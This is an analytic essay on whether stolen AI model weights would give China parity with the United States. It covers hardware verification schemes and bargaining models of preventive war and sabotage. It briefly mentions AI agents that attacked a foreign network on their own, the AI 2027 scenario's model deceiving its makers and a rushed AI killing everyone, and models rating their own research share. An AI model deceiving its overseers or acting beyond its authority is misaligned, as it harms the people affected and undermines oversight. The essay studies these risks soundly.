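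Suppose two enemies are level, and both take precautions that leave a 10 percent chance of disaster. Each wins half the time, so if a win without disaster is worth 1 and any other outcome 0, each side's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. One side considers cutting its precautions, which would double the chance of disaster to 20 percent. If this guarantees victory, its expected payoff rises to 0.8, which is a strong reason to do it. If this raises its chance of winning only to 52 percent, its expected payoff falls to about 0.42, and it is better off staying careful.

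In their model, information about the rival can also help. Two teams that learn they are level race harder, but two that learn they are far apart can both relax, since the leader does not need to take risks and the trailing team has little chance of catching up by taking them. Which effect is larger depends on the race. Under parity by theft, better information would do harm, because the two governments would learn that they are close.

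Neither model includes war or the disputes that start when rivals disagree about who is stronger. A government can also use information about strength to decide when to give way. Events after the missile gap suggest that clarity can have mixed effects in these disputes too. In October 1961 the American deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly announced that the United States was well ahead. That should have ended American fears of falling behind, but Khrushchev also learned from it that his bluff had failed. A year later he put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly, as many historians believe, to make up for the long-range ones he lacked. The crisis that followed, the worst of the Cold War, came when both governments had a more accurate picture of each other's strength than they had in 1960.

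The war did not happen, and the clearer picture may have helped during the crisis, when both leaders knew enough about the consequences to look for a way out. Clearer information about strength seems to calm a government that learns it is safer than it thought and alarm one that finds its weakness exposed. Discovering a theft would alarm the United States by exposing its weakness.

### Chips as something to count

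Compute is the part of AI most like missiles, in that it is the easiest for a rival to observe. Few factories make advanced chips, and large data centers use a lot of power and are visible in satellite images. Kreps suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, so that governments can show what they are doing without letting in intrusive inspectors.

Counting a country's chips gives a reasonable estimate of how large a model it could train, but the estimate goes out of date quickly. At the rate of improvement that Brass-Gershovich and her colleagues report, the same chips can do nearly three times as much after a year of better methods. Someone who knew exactly how many chips China had, but was a year behind on its methods, would underestimate what those chips could do by nearly a factor of three.

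Theft breaks the link between training hardware and capability, because a country that copies a model's weights doesn't need the computers that trained it. Americans counting Chinese chips would therefore underestimate the best model China could run, though they would still be right about how many copies it could run at once. The number of copies matters more in a long war than in a brief crisis, so compute monitoring would give a better picture of China's capability in a long war.

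### Proof from the hardware

A more ambitious idea is to make the chips report what they do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a small security processor to each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could confirm facts about a computation to an inspector, such as how much training went into a model, without revealing the model. That would ease the trade-off that puts AI in the dead zone.

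The two governments would first have to trust the processor. China has reason to be suspicious, given long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from both sides design the processor together and justify every choice, or that each side build its own and the chip shut down if the two processors give different results. Each country might also build the protective casing for the other's chips.

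They would then have to check the factories. If inspectors took apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, they would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one device from a tampered batch of 1,000. For a batch of 100, the chance would be about 10 percent. Training a secret model would take many compromised chips, so inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. Copying a model out of the system might take only one, which this check would almost always miss. Aarne and Petrie propose several other layers of protection.

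Aarne and Petrie also test whether an agreement built on such devices would last. In their example, each side values winning the race at 1.5 times the existing balance, the first to break the agreement has a 75 percent chance of winning, and the renewed race carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. They conclude that these conditions could be enough to keep both sides in. Roughly, if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 1.01, against 1 for keeping it. The two values are almost equal, so if losing is even slightly worse than that, keeping the agreement is the better choice. If cheating went unnoticed long enough to raise the cheater's chance of winning to 90 percent, breaking the agreement would be worth about 1.2, and the agreement would probably fail.

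The earlier each side can detect cheating by the other, the less either gains by it. Aarne and Petrie also describe something closer to parity by consent, in which the leading country lets others run its models privately on protected chips but keeps them from extracting the weights. Both governments would then know they had the same model, and theft cannot give them that knowledge. Aarne and Petrie call such guarantees a big ask, since the leader would be giving away a large advantage.

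### What the two governments have agreed to tell each other

Washington and Beijing have started with much smaller steps. In September 2026 their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and on a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

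On November 10, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

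Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death"), China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control and did not mention limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

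The formal exchange was due a week after the summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI Dialogue Begins"), in Taiwan's United Daily News, gives the date as November 27 and reports that the two teams were settling the agenda and participants through the trade negotiators. By the time the exchange was due, the September agreement had produced a date for it, a principle about human control and a promised alert channel, but no published rules or checks.

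An alert channel could still help if a company's AI agents attacked a foreign network on their own, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face. The company's government could explain what had happened before the victim took it for an act of war. But a sincere warning is hard to tell from a cover story, so the channel would work best if officials had already used it for smaller incidents.

The exchange on testing bears more directly on how strong each side's AI is. If both countries used similar tests before releasing a model, each could interpret the other's published results more easily. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin on November 24, wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. But governments would be sharing their methods, not the results for their secret models, and they are least likely to share results where a surprise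 would be most dangerous. Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that his government would oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, so inspections are unlikely any time soon.

A government that had stolen a model would have no reason to report it through the channel, because it would not consider the theft an incident. The Americans could raise their suspicions there, but they would have to reveal how they knew, and China could deny everything with little consequence, as it has denied accusations of distillation. The Americans would have to judge from traces in their own companies' computers and from anything Chinese systems began to do unexpectedly well.

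## Whether AI moves too fast for parity to last

Parity produced by theft would not last long, even if both governments knew everything about the theft. Spies copy a single model, and the American company keeps building its successor while China learns to run the stolen model. Parity therefore starts to erode immediately. How long it lasts and how dangerous its end is depend on how fast AI advances.

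### A gap that closes and reopens

Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones and a theft closes the gap. The Americans respond by cutting off distillation. From then on China, which has far fewer chips, progresses half as fast as the United States. A year later Chinese spies steal the best American model again. The table measures progress in months of American work, starting from the first theft.

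| Time | American level | Chinese level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the first theft | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| Just after the first theft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 months later | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 months later | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 months later, before the second theft | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Just after the second theft | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The gap between China and the United States averages three months, half what it was before, but it is a month or less for only about two months each year.

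Even this calculation favors China, because it assumes that China can use each stolen model on the day it arrives. If Chinese engineers need two months to get each one working, the United States is two months ahead by the time they finish. The gap then varies between two and eight months and averages five. After two extremely difficult espionage operations, China would be only one month closer, on average, than it was at the start. The result depends on the assumed speeds. China would do better if it advanced at three-quarters of the American pace, but the delay would hurt it at any speed.

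How much a gap of a few months matters depends on the pace of progress. One measure of that pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can handle, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and has doubled faster since. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated roughly four months in May and June 2026. Faster doubling means the same lag leaves a model further behind in ability. A model six months behind handles tasks a little over half as long as the best model can if the doubling time is seven months, about a third as long if it is four, and about a quarter as long if it is three. These figures come mainly from software tasks, and because of METR's warning about long tasks, nobody can say whether the pace held through the second half of 2026.

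Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index between July and mid-September 2026. It had dropped behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The drop in rank overstates how much ground it lost, since several models with similar scores can push another down many places at once. Still, spies who had copied the best American model in July would have held an outdated one within about two months.

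### The theft in AI 2027

The most detailed published story of such a theft is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues released in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models do more and more of the company's own research. In the scenario, China is about six months behind in mid-2026 and has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. Both guesses were close to the later estimates by Epoch AI and Kahl, which suggests the scenario was made with care but is little evidence that the rest of it will happen.

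Chinese intelligence in the story believes it can steal a model perhaps once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. It has to choose between taking the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one. Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research on algorithms by nearly 50 percent. Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027, triples OpenBrain's pace, a gain of 200 percent. On those numbers alone, and ignoring the lost months of use from Agent-1, waiting is the better gamble if the chance of still being able to steal Agent-2 is above 25 percent. A thief who expects only one chance therefore has a reason to wait for a model that matters a great deal, which makes the eventual jump in power larger.

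In the scenario AI 2027, China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. The Americans detect the theft almost immediately, and the president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project. The attacks do little because China has already moved 40 percent of its AI compute to a site without outside connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By March, OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3.

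In AI 2027, China does not steal Agent-3, though the authors have since said that this was close to a toss-up. They stopped at one theft partly because the company and the American government could quickly and cheaply make a second attempt harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China also stays only two or three months behind through 2027, so another copy would gain it little for the extra cost. The company restricts its outside connections so that copying the next model would take more than three months. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, American models would by then handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the stolen model could.

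The argument that China would gain little from a second theft is weaker than it looks. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 speeds up algorithmic progress fourfold, so a two-month delay is equivalent to eight months of ordinary research. The gap in ability therefore grows even as the delay gets shorter, and a government that noticed this might think a second theft well worthwhile. *AI 2027* also treats the effect of sabotage as uncertain. It assumes that each side's efforts would roughly cancel out, but allows that sabotage could slow both projects considerably if attackers had the advantage.

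*AI 2027* argues that the theft makes the race worse, because it shortens the American lead and leaves less room to stop when the company's model shows signs of deceiving its makers. It also predicts that, without a deal, countries facing a rival's superintelligence may fight rather than "effectively surrender". The United States and China don't go to war in either of the story's two endings, but in one of them an AI that was rushed into service because of the race kills everyone.

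### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The scenario depends on AI doing AI research, and companies report that AI already does a lot of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February, though its own models made those ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

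If this work had doubled the pace of progress, model capabilities should be rising about twice as fast. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a doubled pace would be about 28. The top score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The index covers released models, so it could miss a recent acceleration inside a company, but it shows no sustained doubling so far.

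Smaller tests also suggest caution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' results.

AI can write 80 percent of the code without changing the pace of progress, because researchers' other work still takes time. *AI 2027* includes this limit. Its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times faster, but they speed up progress in algorithms only fourfold. Since better algorithms supply about half of all AI progress and additional compute the other half, total progress would be about two and a half times as fast (half of one plus half of four).

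These limits help the side with fewer chips. If 200,000 AI programmers give only a fourfold gain, a country that can run a tenth as many copies of a stolen model should get well over a tenth of the benefit. It would still be short of compute for experiments, which is one of the limits on the gain. So a stolen model that could do research would make China's own progress faster than the half speed in the first example, but probably not as fast as the Americans'.

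### Why a government might fight over a future loss

If the AI gap between the US and China is about to close or will later reopen, one of them expects to be weaker in the future. Copeland thinks this expectation is the main cause of major wars. Fearon's earlier work explains why two rational governments that both see the change coming might still fail to reach a peaceful settlement.

Two states could agree to whatever outcome a war would produce and avoid the deaths and expense, so there should always be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives two main reasons they may still fight. One is that each has private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, which is the danger in a secret theft. The other is a commitment problem. Nobody can enforce an agreement between great powers, so a state that will be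 stronger next year cannot bind itself to keep this year's terms.

Suppose the United States and China are dividing influence in East Asia worth 100 points, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The United States would have a 60 percent chance of winning today, and each side would lose 5 points by fighting. War now is therefore worth an average of 55 points to the United States and 35 to China, so both would rather accept any division that gives the United States between 55 and 65 points than fight.

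Then the Americans learn that China has copied a model and will have it working throughout its armed forces in a year, after which the American chance of winning will be 45 percent. A war would then be worth 50 points to China, which would accept nothing less, so the Americans could keep at most 50. Fighting now is worth 55 to them, so they do better to fight. China would gladly promise to take 40 points forever, which would leave both countries better off than a war would. But the Americans know that in a year China could get at least 10 more by threatening to fight.

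The same steps give a general rule. Let *p* be the declining side's chance of winning now, *Δ* the amount by which that chance will fall, and *c* and *k* the war costs of the declining and rising sides, all in points of the stake. War now is worth *p* − *c* to the declining side. The best peace it can get later is worth *p* − *Δ* + *k*, because the rising side will give up as much as *k* to avoid a war. War now is better when *p* − *c* > *p* − *Δ* + *k*, which simplifies to *Δ* > *c* + *k*, meaning that the expected fall in the declining side's share is larger than both sides' war costs combined. In the example, the fall is 15 and the costs are 10.

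The rule assumes that the fall comes in one step and is permanent, that both governments know the odds and are risk-neutral, and that the costs of war last as long as the prize. It also assumes that both governments care about the long run, so the single year before the change hardly counts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, defines the cost slightly differently, as the fraction *d* of the prize that fighting destroys for good. For patient states, his condition for war is *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *Δ* is the fall in the chance of winning. If war destroys 10 percent of the prize, the fall has to exceed about 11 points. If it destroys half, the fall has to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

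Powell shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. In each, power shifts so far in a single step that the side about to gain cannot offer its rival enough in advance to make up for the shift.

In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Blainey blamed war on disagreement about strength, but here the two states fight because they agree, correctly, that power is shifting. Better inspections or spies would not remove this danger.

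Fearon uses the outbreak of war in 1914 as an example of this problem. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Austria-Hungary feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but Austria-Hungary could not rely on such a promise, because it would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

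Advanced AI makes such promises even harder to make credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues this for the opposite case, in which the United States is the rising power. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. The officials who made the promise may have left office, or changed their minds once dominance was within reach. But a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does, so restraint is easier to demonstrate if American dominance is believed to be temporary. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's two causes to the approach of superintelligence, also treats the commitment problem as the larger of the two.

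Theft changes which government has the motive to attack. While the United States is pulling ahead, China has the motive because it expects to lose. Between the discovery of a theft and the day Chinese forces can use the model, the United States expects to lose and has the motive instead. After that, if the gap is about to reopen, China has the motive again, and it is as strong as it will be for some time.

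Fearon mentions that a rising state can reduce its rival's reason to attack by giving away some of its new strength. European powers did something like this when a state that gained territory let the others take compensating gains. Copying an American model also strengthens China and reduces its reason to attack, but it happens without American consent. The United States gets nothing in return and would not trust China to stop at one model.

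### What nuclear weapons and sabotage do to the rule

The example put the cost of war at 5 points a side, which is unrealistically low for a war between two nuclear powers. If a nuclear exchange would cost each country 1,000 points, ten times the value of the whole prize, each 1 percent chance that the war turns nuclear adds 10 points to each side's expected cost. The fall of 15 points exceeds the two sides' combined ordinary costs by only 5, so a one in 400 chance of nuclear war is enough to make the preventive war not worth fighting. At 5 percent, the combined expected costs reach 110 points, more than the 100 points at stake, so no loss of influence could justify the attack.

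This holds while leaders think AI affects their state's influence. If they come to think it will decide whether their state survives, the prize might be worth 1,000 points, and a 15 percent fall would be worth 150. The war would then be worth fighting unless the chance of a nuclear exchange was at least 7 percent. The risk of nuclear war therefore deters people who share Fearon's doubts about AI dominance more than people who expect superintelligence to overwhelm the loser.

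Sabotage would harm the attacker much less than war would. Suppose a cyberattack on Chinese data centers would lose the Americans 1 point and carry a one in 1,000 chance of leading to nuclear war, an expected loss of another point. If it prevented only a third of the 15-point fall, they would gain 5 points and lose 2, so sabotage would be worthwhile even though war is not. The same arithmetic applies to China when it sees the Americans pulling away.

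If each attack carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of nuclear war, a hundred attacks carry a total risk of nearly 10 percent. A government that judges each operation separately may never notice this, because each one looks low-risk. Sabotage can also fail, as it does in *AI 2027*, where the president takes the risk and gains nothing.

Weapons that favor whoever strikes first make matters worse. Suppose a country would win 60 percent of the time by attacking and 50 percent by waiting to be attacked. That 10-point gap equals the two sides' combined ordinary war costs in the example, and if the gap were any larger, no peaceful division would be safe from a surprise attack. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, since a government that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first. AI that finds flaws in military software could create such an advantage, because a flaw is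 most useful before the other side repairs it. Fearon points out that European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He concludes that a first-strike advantage aggravates other causes of war more than it starts wars by itself.

### Shifts that a rival cannot see

The preventive-war rule treats the coming shift in power as something that happens on its own, like economic growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If a rival can see the decision, it can threaten to attack before the new weapons are ready, which deters the arming and keeps the peace. If the rival cannot see it, a state may hope to finish arming before the rival can respond, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion. Their main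 case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

Stealing a model is a decision of this kind, and it is very hard to detect. In the East Asian example, the Americans gain 5 points by attacking if the theft is real and lose 10 if it is not, so attacking makes sense only if they are more than two-thirds sure. If they would lose 40 points from the theft instead of 15, attacking makes sense once they are more than 25 percent sure. The more a government expects to lose from a theft, the weaker the evidence on which it might act, and the more likely it is to attack a country that has stolen nothing. Low suspicion is still fairly safe, because a government that thought there was a 9 percent chance of a theft, as in the earlier example of an investigation that finds nothing, would not attack even if it stood to lose the full 100 points.

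Debs and Monteiro's argument also explains why the threat of war does not stop theft. A threat deters only if the country making it would gain from carrying it out, and nuclear weapons mean that it almost never would. China can assume that no American president will start a war over AI theft. The destructiveness of nuclear war therefore keeps the peace, but it also leaves China free to try again and the United States looking for a less destructive response.

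### Small steps and one large jump

People who expect AI to progress steadily have a good reply to much of this, because the danger in Powell's account comes from large, rapid shifts. Suppose the American chance of winning falls by 15 points in five yearly steps of 3, and war would still destroy value worth 10 points. The Americans never lose more than 3 points by waiting a year, so attacking is never worthwhile, even though they end up as far behind as they would have been after the single jump. Powell reports a similar result of Fearon's. When two states bargain over territory that itself adds to military strength, and small concessions shift the balance only slightly, the stronger side takes a little at a time and they never fight.

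A government looking back over the five years might feel that it had let itself be cheated. Leaders who see all five steps coming may treat them as a single step. The model assumes that they can always be persuaded to wait another year, which requires the rising side to make waiting worthwhile.

The loss in a repeated cycle of theft and recovery is temporary, but it can still do harm, because a state that is strong for a short time has a motive to use its strength before it fades. Suppose the American chance of winning swings between 60 percent before each theft and 50 percent after it. The Americans will attack at their best moment unless peace gives them at least 55 points on average, and China will attack at its best moment unless it gets at least 45. These demands add up to exactly 100, so a wider swing would leave no division that satisfied both. By this reckoning, a reversible swing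 is as dangerous as a permanent fall of the same size.

But this calculation assumes that the odds on the first day decide the war. If the war lasted two years and each cycle took one year, the lead would change hands during the fighting, and the Americans' chance of winning would be about 55 percent whenever they started. A gain that lasts a few months is worth much less in a long war than in a war that a surprise attack on military software could end in a weekend. Rapid, reversible shifts are therefore less dangerous in general, but the danger is undiminished if either side believes it can win quickly.

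The evidence so far suggests that the shifts are small and reversible. Since 2023 the Chinese lag on Epoch's index has ranged from four to 14 months, a wider swing than the seven months that a theft would typically erase. The lag changed gradually, and neither government treated the changes as a reason to use force. The index has kept rising at nearly the same rate, and Kimi K3 gained and lost its place near the top within a single summer. None of this is evidence about a theft of weights, which would make such a change overnight rather than over many months.

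The main evidence that parity would not last is how fast research automation is growing inside the companies. If Anthropic's 26 percent became 90 and the pace of progress then rose, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and so could the loss of one. The figures available in late 2026 do not show that happening. But a government could act before they did, and if it expected a permanent loss, it would have the motive Fearon describes even if its forecast was wrong. Nuclear weapons would still make open war a very poor option, so it would probably try sabotage first.
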